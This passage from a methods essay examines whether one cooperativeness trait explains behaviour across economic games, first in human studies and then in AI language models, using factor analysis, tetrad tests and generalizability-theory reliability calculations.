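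Chapman and colleagues measured how much money people returned when their partner had sent the least and when their partner had sent the most. These two measures correlated at .86, and giving and sending correlated at .60, so the product for this pairing is .52. Each return measure correlated at .34 with giving and .49 with sending, so the other two products are both .17. The standard errors of these correlations are only about .03 to .06, so chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap. One trait is therefore not enough to explain the correlations among the four measures.

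The products are also consistent with two traits, one behind the return measures and another behind giving and sending. In that case, the two smaller products would be equal and the third would be larger, as they are here, and the correlation between the two traits would be √(.17/.52), or about .57. The same pattern would appear if there were a single trait and the two return measures had something extra in common, which they probably do because they come from the same role in the same game. Dropping one of the return measures would remove this problem, but the three remaining indicators would be too few to test for a single trait.

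Data can also pass the test too easily when the correlations are weak. The Norwegian study by Reigstad and colleagues included a second dictator game, in which others could punish the least generous player. The three products for this game, the first dictator game, the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma are .011, .026 and .033. In samples of several hundred, differences this small could well be due to chance. But with correlations this weak, all three products will be close to zero almost regardless of what causes the behaviour, so passing the test is little evidence of a common trait.

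Even a convincing pass doesn't show that a common trait causes the correlations. Suppose behaviour in these games depends on a thousand small, unrelated influences of equal strength, such as habits, beliefs about strangers and ways of reading the instructions. Dictator giving depends on a random 64% of them, contributions on 49%, returns on 36% and the prisoner's dilemma on 25%. Two games correlate because some influences affect both, and the expected correlation is the square root of the product of their shares. For giving and contributions that is √(.64 × .49), or .56, as in the table. The other five correlations also match, so all three products are .168, even though there is no common trait. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument against Spearman's general factor in 1916. Because the two explanations predict the same correlations, more data of the same kind can't distinguish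 them, but an intervention might.

The test would also fail to detect a trait that makes agents both more generous and more harmful. If the fourth indicator were restraint with a loading of −.5, the three products would still match, at −.168 each.

### Types of player instead of a scale

Some studies look for groups of players who behave alike instead of starting from correlations. Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, recruited 541 visitors to a fair in Barcelona and had each make a series of choices between cooperating and defecting. The payoffs changed from round to round, which created four kinds of game: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the snowdrift game and the harmony game. In the snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and both do worst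 if both defect. In the harmony game, cooperating is best for everyone.

They calculated each person's cooperation rate in the four games and used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar rates. Five groups gave the best separation:

| Type | Share of people | Where they mostly cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | Harmony game, if it doesn't leave them behind the partner |
| Pessimist | 21% | Harmony and snowdrift |
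| Optimist | 20% | Harmony and stag hunt |
| Trustful | 17% | All four games |
| Undefined | 12% | About half the time in every game |

An ideal optimist and an ideal pessimist would both get a cooperativeness score of .50, because each cooperates in two of the four games. But they make opposite choices in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, because the optimist tries for the best possible outcome and the pessimist avoids the worst one. If everyone followed the rule for their type exactly, and the undefined group cooperated half the time, cooperation in those two games would correlate at only about .05 across people. The envious and trustful groups differ as a single scale would predict, but the scale can't separate the optimists from the pessimists.

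This doesn't prove that people come in distinct types. A clustering algorithm divides people into groups even if they vary smoothly, and two continuous scales, one for willingness to cooperate and one for caution, might describe these players about as well. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues report much higher risk aversion among pessimists (.73) than among optimists (.32), but they calculated it from the same stag hunt and snowdrift choices that define the two groups, so it is not independent evidence. Cooperating in a stag hunt or a harmony game also need not involve any sacrifice, so the results give more reason for caution about scores that include coordination games than about a score built only from giving.

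### A general factor plus factors for single games

A bifactor model allows for both a common trait and the peculiarities of each game. For decision i in game j, it has the equation

xᵢⱼ = λᵢⱼG + σᵢⱼSⱼ + εᵢⱼ

G is the general factor, which affects every decision. Sⱼ is a specific factor that affects only decisions in game j, and σᵢⱼ (sigma) is the loading on it. Someone might give a lot in dictator games partly because of a general willingness to cooperate and partly because of a particular dislike of seeing a stranger get nothing. Peysakhovich and colleagues described cooperation in roughly these terms, but they couldn't have fitted this model because each specific factor needs at least three decisions and their participants played each game once.

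McAuliffe and colleagues used a version that gives one game no specific factor. That game then defines the general factor, and the specific factors describe how the other games depart from it. They chose returns in the trust game as the reference, arguing that several motives, including reciprocity and a wish for equality, favour paying back someone who took a risk. In a dictator game, by contrast, players can tell themselves that they got the money by a fair draw.

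This model fitted well, with an RMSEA of .034, but a model with three correlated factors and no general factor had the same RMSEA. The data are therefore equally compatible with one broad disposition plus some narrow ones and with three related dispositions. Choosing a different reference game would not have changed the fit, but it would have changed what the general factor means. With returns as the reference, the general factor is roughly trustworthiness, and with dictator giving it would be closer to altruism.

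Bifactor models also have many free loadings, so they often fit data that some other process produced. When the data can't support all the factors, the software may return impossible values, such as a negative error variance. Good fit does show that a general factor is compatible with the data, and near-zero loadings on that factor would be good evidence against it. Interpreting the factor as cooperativeness requires evidence from outside the model.

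### Prediction outside the games

If the general factor is a broad trait, it should predict behaviour that doesn't involve anonymous strangers and free money. McAuliffe and colleagues compared how participants played with their answers to questionnaires about their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness. They also had 587 friends, relatives and others rate 221 of the participants on the same questionnaires. These outside ratings were useful because people who want to look good may both share money in a laboratory and describe themselves favourably.

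Single games did badly. Dictator giving, the standard measure of altruism, correlated at .04 with self-rated altruism and .03 with altruism as rated by others. The general factor did better:

| Questionnaire | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, self-rated | .20 | .10 |
| Altruism, rated by others | .17 | .15 |
| Trust, self-rated | .21 | .00 |
| Trust, rated by others | .19 | .04 |
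| Trustworthiness, self-rated | .14 | .16 |
| Trustworthiness, rated by others | .33 | .24 |

All the first-session correlations except the one with self-rated trustworthiness were statistically significant. When 200 of the participants played again at least a week later, only the correlation with trustworthiness as rated by others was still significant. Even that correlation shifted to the factor specific to dictator games when the model allowed for it.

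Other results don't fit well with the idea that the first results were a fluke. Individual differences in play were fairly stable, with correlations of .60 to .71 between sessions, and the bifactor model fitted well both times. The smaller sample can explain some of the lost significance, but not the fall from .21 to .00 for self-rated trust. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that people first played by habits from everyday life, where stinginess damages a reputation, and then learned that it had no such consequence in the laboratory. Average dictator giving fell from 36% to 29% and donations to charity from 54% to 38% of earnings, while the amount sent in the trust game, which can benefit a selfish player, barely changed. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the factor structure of a set of games and the ranking of people can stay largely the same while the score stops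 predicting conduct elsewhere.

Other studies have also found weak links. Peysakhovich and colleagues found that average cooperation in their games predicted how strongly people endorsed cooperative values, but not how much past cooperative behaviour they reported. Mosleh and colleagues had 4,846 people play a voting game in which nobody earned anything if the two teams deadlocked. People who gave more in a dictator game were slightly more willing to vote for the other team when it was ahead. An increase of one standard deviation in giving was associated with an increase in this willingness of .05 standard deviations early in the game and .08 late in the game. Compromising could also earn the voter money, so it isn't a pure sign of generosity.

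Personality questionnaires predict play about as weakly. A meta-analysis by Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) covered 51 personality traits, whose average correlations with prosocial behaviour in games ranged from −.18 to .26. Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, tested whether different traits matter in different games, using data from 2,479 people. General concern for others explained 1.7% of the variation in the amount people sent in a trust game and 0.7% of the variation in public goods contributions, and the second figure was not significantly above zero. Beliefs about whether other people are prosocial predicted behaviour in both games where players depended on someone else's unknown choice. These results give some support to the idea that games which look alike on a list of cooperative behaviours draw on different dispositions.

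Researchers disagree about whether correlations this small count for or against a trait. Haesevoets and colleagues (2015) found a mean correlation of .22 among seven games and concluded that dispositions have little effect, since .22 squared is less than 5%. McAuliffe and colleagues argue that a broad trait should have only a weak effect on behavior in any single situation. They also object to squaring the correlation. If two games have the same loading λ on a common cause, their correlation is λ², which is already the share of each game's variation that comes from the cause. On that calculation the trait explains 22%. The algebra is right, but it assumes a common cause, which is the point in dispute, so the correlation alone can't show that a trait explains 22% of the variation.

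Suppose we pick two people at random and guess that the one with more of the general factor is also the one whom friends and relatives rate higher. If both measures follow a bell curve, the first-session correlation of .17 for altruism makes this guess right about 55% of the time, and the correlation of .33 for trustworthiness makes it right about 61% of the time. Both figures assume that the general factor and the ratings are free of random error, so a guess based on an actual score would be right slightly less often.

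## What the tests show for AI agents

Researchers can look for a common trait in AI agents by running the same analyses on models instead of people. Models are easier to test repeatedly, since an evaluator can have one play a game hundreds of times with no memory of earlier matches. But even a large sample in this field has only a few dozen models, while the studies of people had hundreds or thousands of participants.

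### Cooperation and trust in 25 models

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) reports how 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. Ten of the games count as cooperation games: four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three public goods games, a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that everyone splits equally, and a choice about whether to visit a bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded.

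Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These rates cover all ten games, according to the supplementary data, although one of the paper's figures labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Each percentage is therefore a composite, and it includes a bar game in which the cooperative choice isn't obvious.

Affonso also reports a trust index, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the amount a model entrusts to its partner. It ranged from .03 for GPT-5 Nano to .66 for Claude Opus 4.5, and Affonso describes this as parallel to the pattern for cooperation. The averages for each developer give some idea of how close the parallel is:

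| Developer | Models | Cooperation | Trust index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 55.2% | .57 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% | .45 |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% | .50 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 33.8% | .41 |
| Google | 6 | 32.2% | .44 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 28.3% | .40 |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9% | .59 |

Cooperation and trust correlate at only .09 across these seven averages, but at .79 when Meta is excluded. Meta's only entry, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated less than most models but trusted more than the average Anthropic model. Seven averages are too few for a firm conclusion, and they hide large differences between models from the same developer (OpenAI's range from 1.5% to 53.7%). Still, the .79 correlation is weak evidence for a common trait, because adding one model nearly eliminates it.

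Affonso's finding that bargaining demands are unrelated to cooperation is also uncertain. When models played each other, they demanded between 32% and 51% of the total, a range so narrow that a real relationship would be hard to see. Affonso also reports that in one bargaining game Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%, while OpenAI's newest models, which were less cooperative, demanded more. This suggests that demands and cooperation may be related.

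The paper includes a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of many measures that capture as much of their variation as possible. The first component accounts for 24.8% of the variation and the second for 10.1%. Most of the measures describe a model's style of play in each game, such as how consistently it repeats a choice, so the first component is not a cooperativeness factor.

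### Similar averages, different behaviour

Most of the cooperation games last ten rounds, and the agents learn this from the prompt at the start. No one can punish a player for defecting in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have similar averages, 71.5% and 69.0%, but in the last round Opus cooperated 56.9% of the time and Sonnet 32.2%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 56.2% and cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine, but never in round ten.

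Affonso suggests that models which cooperate to the end treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that they may just not reason backwards from the last round. The rate of cooperation in the last round therefore depends on strategic ability as well as willingness to cooperate. Either way, someone choosing an agent for one-off deals would probably care more about this rate than about the average rate.

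Models with similar averages can also respond differently to a partner's last move. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 38.5% of the time and Mistral's Ministral 14B 37.5%. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated in 62.9% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 5.6% after its partner had defected. The rates for Ministral were 48.3% and 24.1%. If p is the share of the partner's moves that are cooperative, then, leaving aside the first round,

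cooperation rate = p × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − p) × (rate after defection)

With partners that cooperate 80% of the time, this gives 51% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 43% for Ministral. With partners that cooperate 30% of the time, it gives 23% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 31% for Ministral. The two models tie when partners cooperate about 56% of the time, so which counts as more cooperative depends on the partners they play.

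This is a problem for the whole ranking, because the 25 models didn't face the same partners. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. These models played five trials for each combination of game and partner. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination.

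Claude Opus 4.6, in the frontier group, has a reported cooperation rate of 71.5%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in the other group, has one of 39.8%, a gap of 32 points. But partners had just cooperated before 72% of Opus's decisions and only 50% of Haiku's. If we set p to .50 for both models, the formula gives 49% for Opus and 37% for Haiku, a gap of 12 points. This rough correction may go too far, since Opus always cooperated in the first round and probably prompted some of its partners' cooperation that way. Among the sixteen models that played each other, cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 56.8%, which is a safer figure than 1.5% to 71.5%.

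A model can also have a high average because it cooperates regardless of its situation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated about half as often when their partners kept changing than when they kept the same partner, but a Qwen model cooperated every time in both conditions. Falcon and Gemma models cooperated almost every time, while Phi and Llama models varied much more from round to round.

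An evaluator also can't assume that a score carries over to the next version of a model. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. All of these models were in the group of sixteen, so a change in the experiment's design doesn't explain the shifts. If AI models do have a lasting disposition to cooperate, it may change when the developer trains a new version.

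### Ratings based on winning

In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) tested whether one number can summarise how a model performs across five social games. Eight models played 928 matches, with two to five players in each. Depending on the game, they formed coalitions to divide a benefit, agreed on a schedule despite different preferences, shared a limited resource, tried to eliminate each other, or tried to pick the highest number that nobody else picked. In each round, players exchanged messages, predicted each other's moves and then acted.

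The researchers gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess. If models i and j have ratings wᵢ and wⱼ, the predicted probability that i gets the higher reward is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((wⱼ − wᵢ)/400))

GPT-5 had the highest rating, 1603, and Mistral Small 24B had the lowest, 1420. The rating formula gives GPT-5 a 74% chance of outperforming Mistral Small 24B, which fits the finding that Mistral Small 24B did better about a quarter of the time.

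Shoresh and colleagues measured how well the ratings predict winners using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that, given one comparison a model won and another it lost, the ratings gave the model better odds in the one it won. An AUC of .50 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A single rating per model achieved .67, and adding a correction for each model in each game raised this to .69. When the researchers replaced the single rating with one to seven separate skills, whose weights could differ between games, the AUC was between .67 and .70.

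They conclude that the models differ modestly on a single scale of social intelligence. The result counts against a complicated set of skills, but it is weaker evidence for a single skill than it may seem. Several skills are hard to tell apart with only eight models, and if luck decides many matches, adding skills can't improve the predictions much.

The rankings were fairly similar from game to game. The average Kendall's tau between the ranking in a single game and the overall ranking was .68. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 84% of pairs were in the same order. One exception was Kimi-K2, which was fourth overall but second in the elimination game and seventh in the shared-resource game, where it was only ten rating points behind fourth place.

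Even a perfect scale of this kind would not measure cooperativeness, because the ratings depend on who gets the higher reward. Consider a public goods game in which four players have 100 points each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the contributors end with 150 points each and the free-rider with 250. The free-rider beats all three, although everyone would have had 200 if all four had contributed everything.

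Shoresh and colleagues partly address this by also comparing models that played separately against identical opponents, so a model gains no advantage from lowering the other players' scores along with its own. But a model whose three partners all contribute still ends with 250 points if it free-rides and 200 if it contributes. Over many rounds, free-riding may earn less than cooperating, for example if a shared fishery collapses. A model's rating therefore depends partly on whether the chosen games reward cooperation.

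The same study measured seven features of play, including how accurately a model predicted others, how much it influenced them, and how much its choices harmed them. Harming others was associated with higher rewards in some games and lower rewards in others. Predicting winners from these features instead of a fixed rating gave an AUC of .75 for models left out of the fitting, and .82 when each game had its own weights. The features come from the same match whose winner they predict, so these figures aren't forecasts. They do suggest that a profile of several features keeps useful information that a single rating loses.

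The Concordia contest raises a similar question about what its ranking measures. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest as a test of "general cooperative intelligence", defined as the ability to find and use opportunities for mutual gain with many partners in many settings. Contestants submitted agents that took part in five kinds of simulated story: friends choosing a pub, people haggling, the formation of a state, workers organising, and a reality show. In some runs, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, while in others the agent joined a group made up mostly of other characters.

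This score is a closer measure of cooperativeness than winning is, because it depends on the share of the group that plays jointly cooperative strategies. But it reflects both willingness to cooperate and skill. An agent that wants to cooperate scores badly if it can't persuade anyone, and a selfish agent may score well if it recognises a profitable deal.

Smith and colleagues' use of "general" also doesn't imply a common trait. They base their definition on an account of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so the score is a composite of performance across settings. The agents did moderately well at negotiation and poorly where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. This shows only that some settings were harder, not whether the same agents did best in all of them. Even if the same agents did, the result would mostly be about the code that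 contestants wrote around a language model, the only part they submitted.

### Predicting one dilemma from another

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used newer models and a more demanding test, asking whether the preferences a model shows in one game predict its choices in another. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played three dilemmas. One was a public goods game, one required players to contribute enough together to avoid a possible loss, and one let them take from a shared resource that could run out.

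In all three games, the researchers assumed that an agent values outcomes according to the same formula, which apart from a constant is

U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE

X is the agent's own payoff, Y the partner's payoff and E an environmental outcome. The weight θₐ is the share of the agent's concern for money that goes to the partner, so an agent with a weight of 0 is selfish and one with a weight of .5 values both players' payoffs equally. The other weights show how much the agent cares about money (θₘ), avoiding inequality (θₑ) and the environment (θᵥ).

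A low contribution doesn't necessarily mean a low θₐ, because the agent may have failed to think ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the weights together with habits such as planning only one round ahead, repeating the last choice and choosing at random. They also told the model its partner's rule, which removed most of the uncertainty about what the partner would do.

Models fitted to choices in one dilemma predicted choices in the others to some extent. But preferences estimated from 15 separate choice tasks, including standard tests in which the agent divides money between itself and someone else, did not consistently predict play in the dilemmas. This is a reason for caution about any score that relies on dictator giving. McAuliffe and colleagues similarly found that dictator giving hardly predicted altruism outside the laboratory.

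The transfer between dilemmas is some evidence for lasting preferences, but not for a single trait of cooperativeness. The formula has several separate weights, and most of the differences between agents came from the researchers' prompts, which used 24 descriptions of what the agent should care about. If an instruction to value others' payoffs changes play in all three games, the model is following the instruction consistently. This doesn't show that models without such instructions differ from each other in the same ways.

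### Tests that nobody has run

Researchers have tried parts of several earlier tests on AI agents. Some cooperative behaviours correlate with each other, and Affonso sorted models into types by how they respond to cooperation and defection, much as other researchers did with visitors to a fair. When Zhang and colleagues changed a model's internal activity, its behaviour in several giving games changed together. But nobody seems to have fitted a one-factor or bifactor model to cooperation games across AI models, or run a tetrad test on them. The main obstacle is that there is no full set of results in which many models play every game with the same partners. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), which covers 41 models and six games, reports that cooperation depends on the structure of the game, so cooperativeness could well fail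 such a test.

Other AI benchmarks often lack this kind of evidence too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that only 53.4% came with evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. In 61.2% of cases, the developers defined what they were measuring as a combination of several parts. The paper recommends measuring each part separately, as a profile does.

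In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) give an example of a thorough check. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, then tested whether benchmarks of the same concept rank models more alike than benchmarks of different concepts do. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked models differently. A shared scoring method also predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. A common measure of social bias ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Kruasom's warning about shared methods therefore applies to AI benchmarks too, and each kind of cooperative behaviour needs to be tested with games in several formats.

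Desai and colleagues also used a test that would suit giving and restraint. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them once from a single trait behind both benchmarks and once from a separate trait for each. Using separate traits raised the AUC most, by .062, when one benchmark measured refusal of harmful requests and the other measured refusal of harmless ones. The AUC rose by .021 for two benchmarks of harmful requests and by .010 for two of harmless ones. If two giving games needed only one trait but a giving game and a money-burning game needed two, an evaluator would have a good reason not to treat giving and money-burning games as measures of the same thing.

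This method has only been tried on tasks with a single response, so it would suit a dictator game better than a ten-round dilemma. It also can't show that a composite is wrong. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate.

Factor analysis is possible with fewer models, but the results are fragile. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes ten models by seven scores from five games, such as how often they took the aggressive option in the game of chicken. Two components, roughly competitiveness and trust, account for 69% of the variation. But with only ten models, two components would account for about 60% on average even if all seven scores were unrelated.

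*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses a larger sample and finds five factors in models' self-reports. It finds the factors in one half of the repeated runs and checks them in the other, but both halves include the same 25 models, so agreement between the halves can't show that the factors would hold for other models. Researchers also can't take self-reports or simple choice tasks at face value. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examines both in dozens of models and attributes most of the models' apparent profiles to the measurement methods.

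Related models also provide less information than the same number of independent models. If 25 independent models produced a correlation of .40 between two games, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .01 to .69. If models from the same developer were so alike that Affonso's 25 amounted to only seven independent cases, the interval would run from −.51 to .89. The effective number of independent cases is probably somewhere between seven and 25, because closely related models can still differ sharply. Mammadli and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 took the aggressive option in 96% of chicken games, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. Desai and colleagues account for similarities within model families by resampling whole families when they calculate confidence intervals. Extra runs of the same models make each indicator more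 precise but don't add independent cases.

General ability is another possible source of correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that ordinary factor models of benchmark scores produce a dominant factor that mostly reflects model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, and which allows for measurement error. General ability could similarly affect scores in cooperation games, since a more able agent may understand the rules better or work out that nobody can punish a defection in the last round.

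Suppose two cooperation indicators correlate at .40 with each other and at .60 with a reasoning test. The correlation that remains after we remove the part linked to reasoning is

(.40 − .60 × .60) / √((1 − .60²)(1 − .60²)) = .04 / .64

or about .06. Almost all of the apparent cooperativeness factor would then be reasoning ability. An evaluator can check for this by giving every model a separate reasoning test, preferably one that involves no other players.

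## Deciding whether to average across games

An evaluator can have good reasons to average an agent's scores across several games even if no common trait underlies them. The mean might estimate a trait, describe how the agent behaves across a defined set of situations, or reflect what the evaluator values. Each use needs different evidence, and a mean that is very reliable for one purpose can be unreliable for another.

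### Three reasons to take a mean

If one trait drives behaviour in every game, a mean can estimate it because the errors in the separate games partly cancel. This works best when the errors are independent and the loadings are similar, though they don't have to be equal. With standardised loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5, the trait explains 75% of the variation in a plain mean and 78% in an optimally weighted one. A loading with the wrong sign makes the mean a much worse estimate. With loadings of .8, .6 and .6, the trait explains 71% of the variation in the mean, but adding a fourth game with a loading of −.4 reduces this to 51%.

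Errors that the games share are also a serious problem, because averaging doesn't cancel them. Suppose every game has a loading of .6, so error makes up .64 of each game's variance. If the errors are independent, the mean of four games has an error variance of .64/4, or .16. If the errors correlate at .25, perhaps because every game uses the same prompt template, the error variance of the mean can't fall below .64 × .25, which is also .16. Four independently designed games are then as good as an unlimited number that share a template. Anyone who averages games to reduce error should also test for a common trait first.

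The second justification for averaging doesn't assume that a single trait underlies the scores. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) applies it to military jobs. A commander sees someone do a few tasks but wants to know how well that person does the whole job, so the tasks need to represent the job. Even if a soldier is good at repairing radios and bad at driving, the mean score on a representative sample of tasks still estimates overall performance.

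For an AI agent, the evaluator would list the situations that matter and choose games that represent them. If 70% of a purchasing agent's dealings will be with regular suppliers, about 70% of its test games should involve a repeated partner. The dictator game and its relatives became standard because they suit laboratory experiments, so their average score doesn't represent any particular set of real dealings. The choice of situations also limits who can use the result. Brennan (1992) notes in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* that one investigator's set of acceptable test conditions may be of little interest to another.

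The third justification is that the mean represents what the evaluator values. Its weights determine how much generosity makes up for a lack of restraint. Correlations between the games can't show whether those weights are right, so the evaluator has to defend them as a value judgment, even if they are equal. The mean describes only the games included in it.

### More games or more runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to rank agents by how they would behave across all the games in some large set, but can test them on only k of these games, with n runs of each. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that separates the sources of error in a score, gives the reliability of the mean:

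reliability = σ²_a / (σ²_a + σ²_ag/k + σ²_e/(kn))

The evaluator wants to detect σ²_a, the variance of the agents' true averages over the whole set of games. σ²_ag reflects how much the agents' relative standing changes from game to game, as when agent A is the most generous of the four invented agents but has the least restraint. σ²_e is the variance between runs of the same agent in the same game. Extra games reduce the error from both σ²_ag and σ²_e, but extra runs reduce only the error from σ²_e.

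If the three variances are .02, .03 and .01, the formula gives these results:

| Games | Runs of each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | .39 |
| 1 | Unlimited | .40 |
| 4 | 10 | .72 |
| 10 | 10 | .87 |
| 40 | 1 | .95 |

With forty plays per agent, reliability is .40 if all the plays are in one game, .72 if they are spread over four games, and .95 if they are spread over forty. Running one game a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how an agent plays that game, but it doesn't show how the agent plays the others.

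With four games and ten runs of each, the error in an agent's mean has a standard deviation of √(.03/4 + .01/40), or about .09. For the difference between two agents' means, it is about .12. If these variances applied to the invented agents, B's lead over C (.70 to .66) would be weak evidence that B would also be more cooperative in other games.

The calculation changes if the evaluator cares about exactly these four games, as under the third justification. Brennan explains that when the tasks are fixed, differences between agents on particular tasks count as real differences rather than error. The term σ²_ag/k is then included in the numerator as well as the denominator. With the same data, reliability rises from .72 to .99 and the standard deviation of the error in B's lead falls to about .02, but these figures apply only to claims about these four games.

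We can apply the same method to the table of four agents, although four are too few for a serious estimate. The mean of giving, contributions and returns has an estimated reliability of .99. Adding restraint makes the estimate of σ²_a negative, because the agents' four-game means are closer together than we would expect from their variation across games alone. Analysts normally treat a negative estimate as zero, so the estimated reliability of the four-game mean is also zero. With one value per game, this calculation is equivalent to alpha, so a high result doesn't establish a common trait.

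A ranking is also easier to support than a minimum score. If every agent plays the same games, a game in which everyone cooperates raises all the means equally, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it can lift an agent over a threshold of .65. When scores are compared with a threshold, Brennan recommends an index that adds the variance of the game averages, divided by k, to the error. If this variance were .04, the index for four games with ten runs would be .53. Averages can differ a lot between real games. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, play was close to the best joint outcome 64% of the time in a coordination game but only 0.5% of the time in a game about a shared resource.

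Reliability also depends on which agents the evaluator compares. If the agents are so alike that σ²_a is .005 instead of .02, the reliability of four games with ten runs falls from .72 to .39. The choice of games can also lower reliability. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the standard deviation of models' coordination scores was only 6% of their mean, so coordination games would do little to distinguish those models.

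In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied formulas of this kind to 22 benchmarks of AI agents. Each agent consisted of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its answers into actions. On nine of the benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was .94 to .99 for complete agents but .15 to .84 for the underlying models, because some models did better with one scaffold than another. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability for models by at most .10. On one web-browsing benchmark, it would rise only from .148 to .153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise the reliability for models from about .44 to .75.

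These benchmarks test abilities such as programming and customer service, so the figures don't carry over to cooperation games, but the lesson about what to test probably does. A company buying a complete agent should test it as sold, whereas a researcher who wants to describe the model should test it with several scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues also found that plain means can be misleading when, as in their data, not every model has been tested on every benchmark or with every scaffold. Models' mean scores agreed only moderately with their ranks on four other benchmarks (an average Kendall's tau of .46). An estimate that accounted for the scaffolds and benchmarks behind each score agreed better (.79). Each comparison covers only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The cooperation rates of the 25 models discussed earlier have a similar problem, since the models didn't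 all face the same partners.

### Games in which cooperation pays

Two games that both offer a choice called "cooperate" can measure different things. In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) tested whether generosity explains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They studied 278 people, mostly students from the Boston area. In each round, a player could pay 2 units to give the partner a larger amount. The computer had a 1/8 chance of reversing each player's move. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another round with the same partner. When the repeated game was over, most participants divided $6 between themselves and a stranger.

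Each participant played one of four versions, in which cooperating gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times what the cooperator paid. In the 1.5 version, the only equilibrium is for everyone to always defect. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.) In the other three, self-interested players can also sustain cooperation, because a partner may respond to defection by defecting later.

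In the 1.5 version, people who gave something to the stranger cooperated about 16 percentage points more often than people who gave nothing. In the other versions, the difference was about 4 points and not statistically significant. People who gave nothing were even slightly less likely to always defect in those versions, though this could be chance (p = .059). A selfish player who understands the game has a good reason to cooperate when cooperating earns more points. In the other versions, at least 75% of participants rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the partner as a reason to cooperate.

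The contrast between the versions is less certain than the separate results suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference runs from about −6 to 14 points, so generosity may still have a modest effect when cooperation pays. In a direct test, the effect differed significantly between the versions only after Dreber and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as age and gender. Participants also played the dictator game last, so earlier winnings could have affected their gifts, but controlling for total earnings did not change the main pattern.

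These results make it hard to justify averaging dictator giving with a profitable repeated dilemma as two measures of one trait. They also help explain why Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand found substantial correlations between games. Their participants played each game once, so nobody could gain from a partner's gratitude in later rounds. For AI agents, a cooperation rate from one-shot dilemmas, or from the last round of a repeated one, therefore matches dictator giving better than a ten-round average does. The ten-round average can still belong in a mean that represents real dealings. A company whose agents will deal with the same suppliers for years may care much more about that average than about gifts to strangers.

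### The same game in different words

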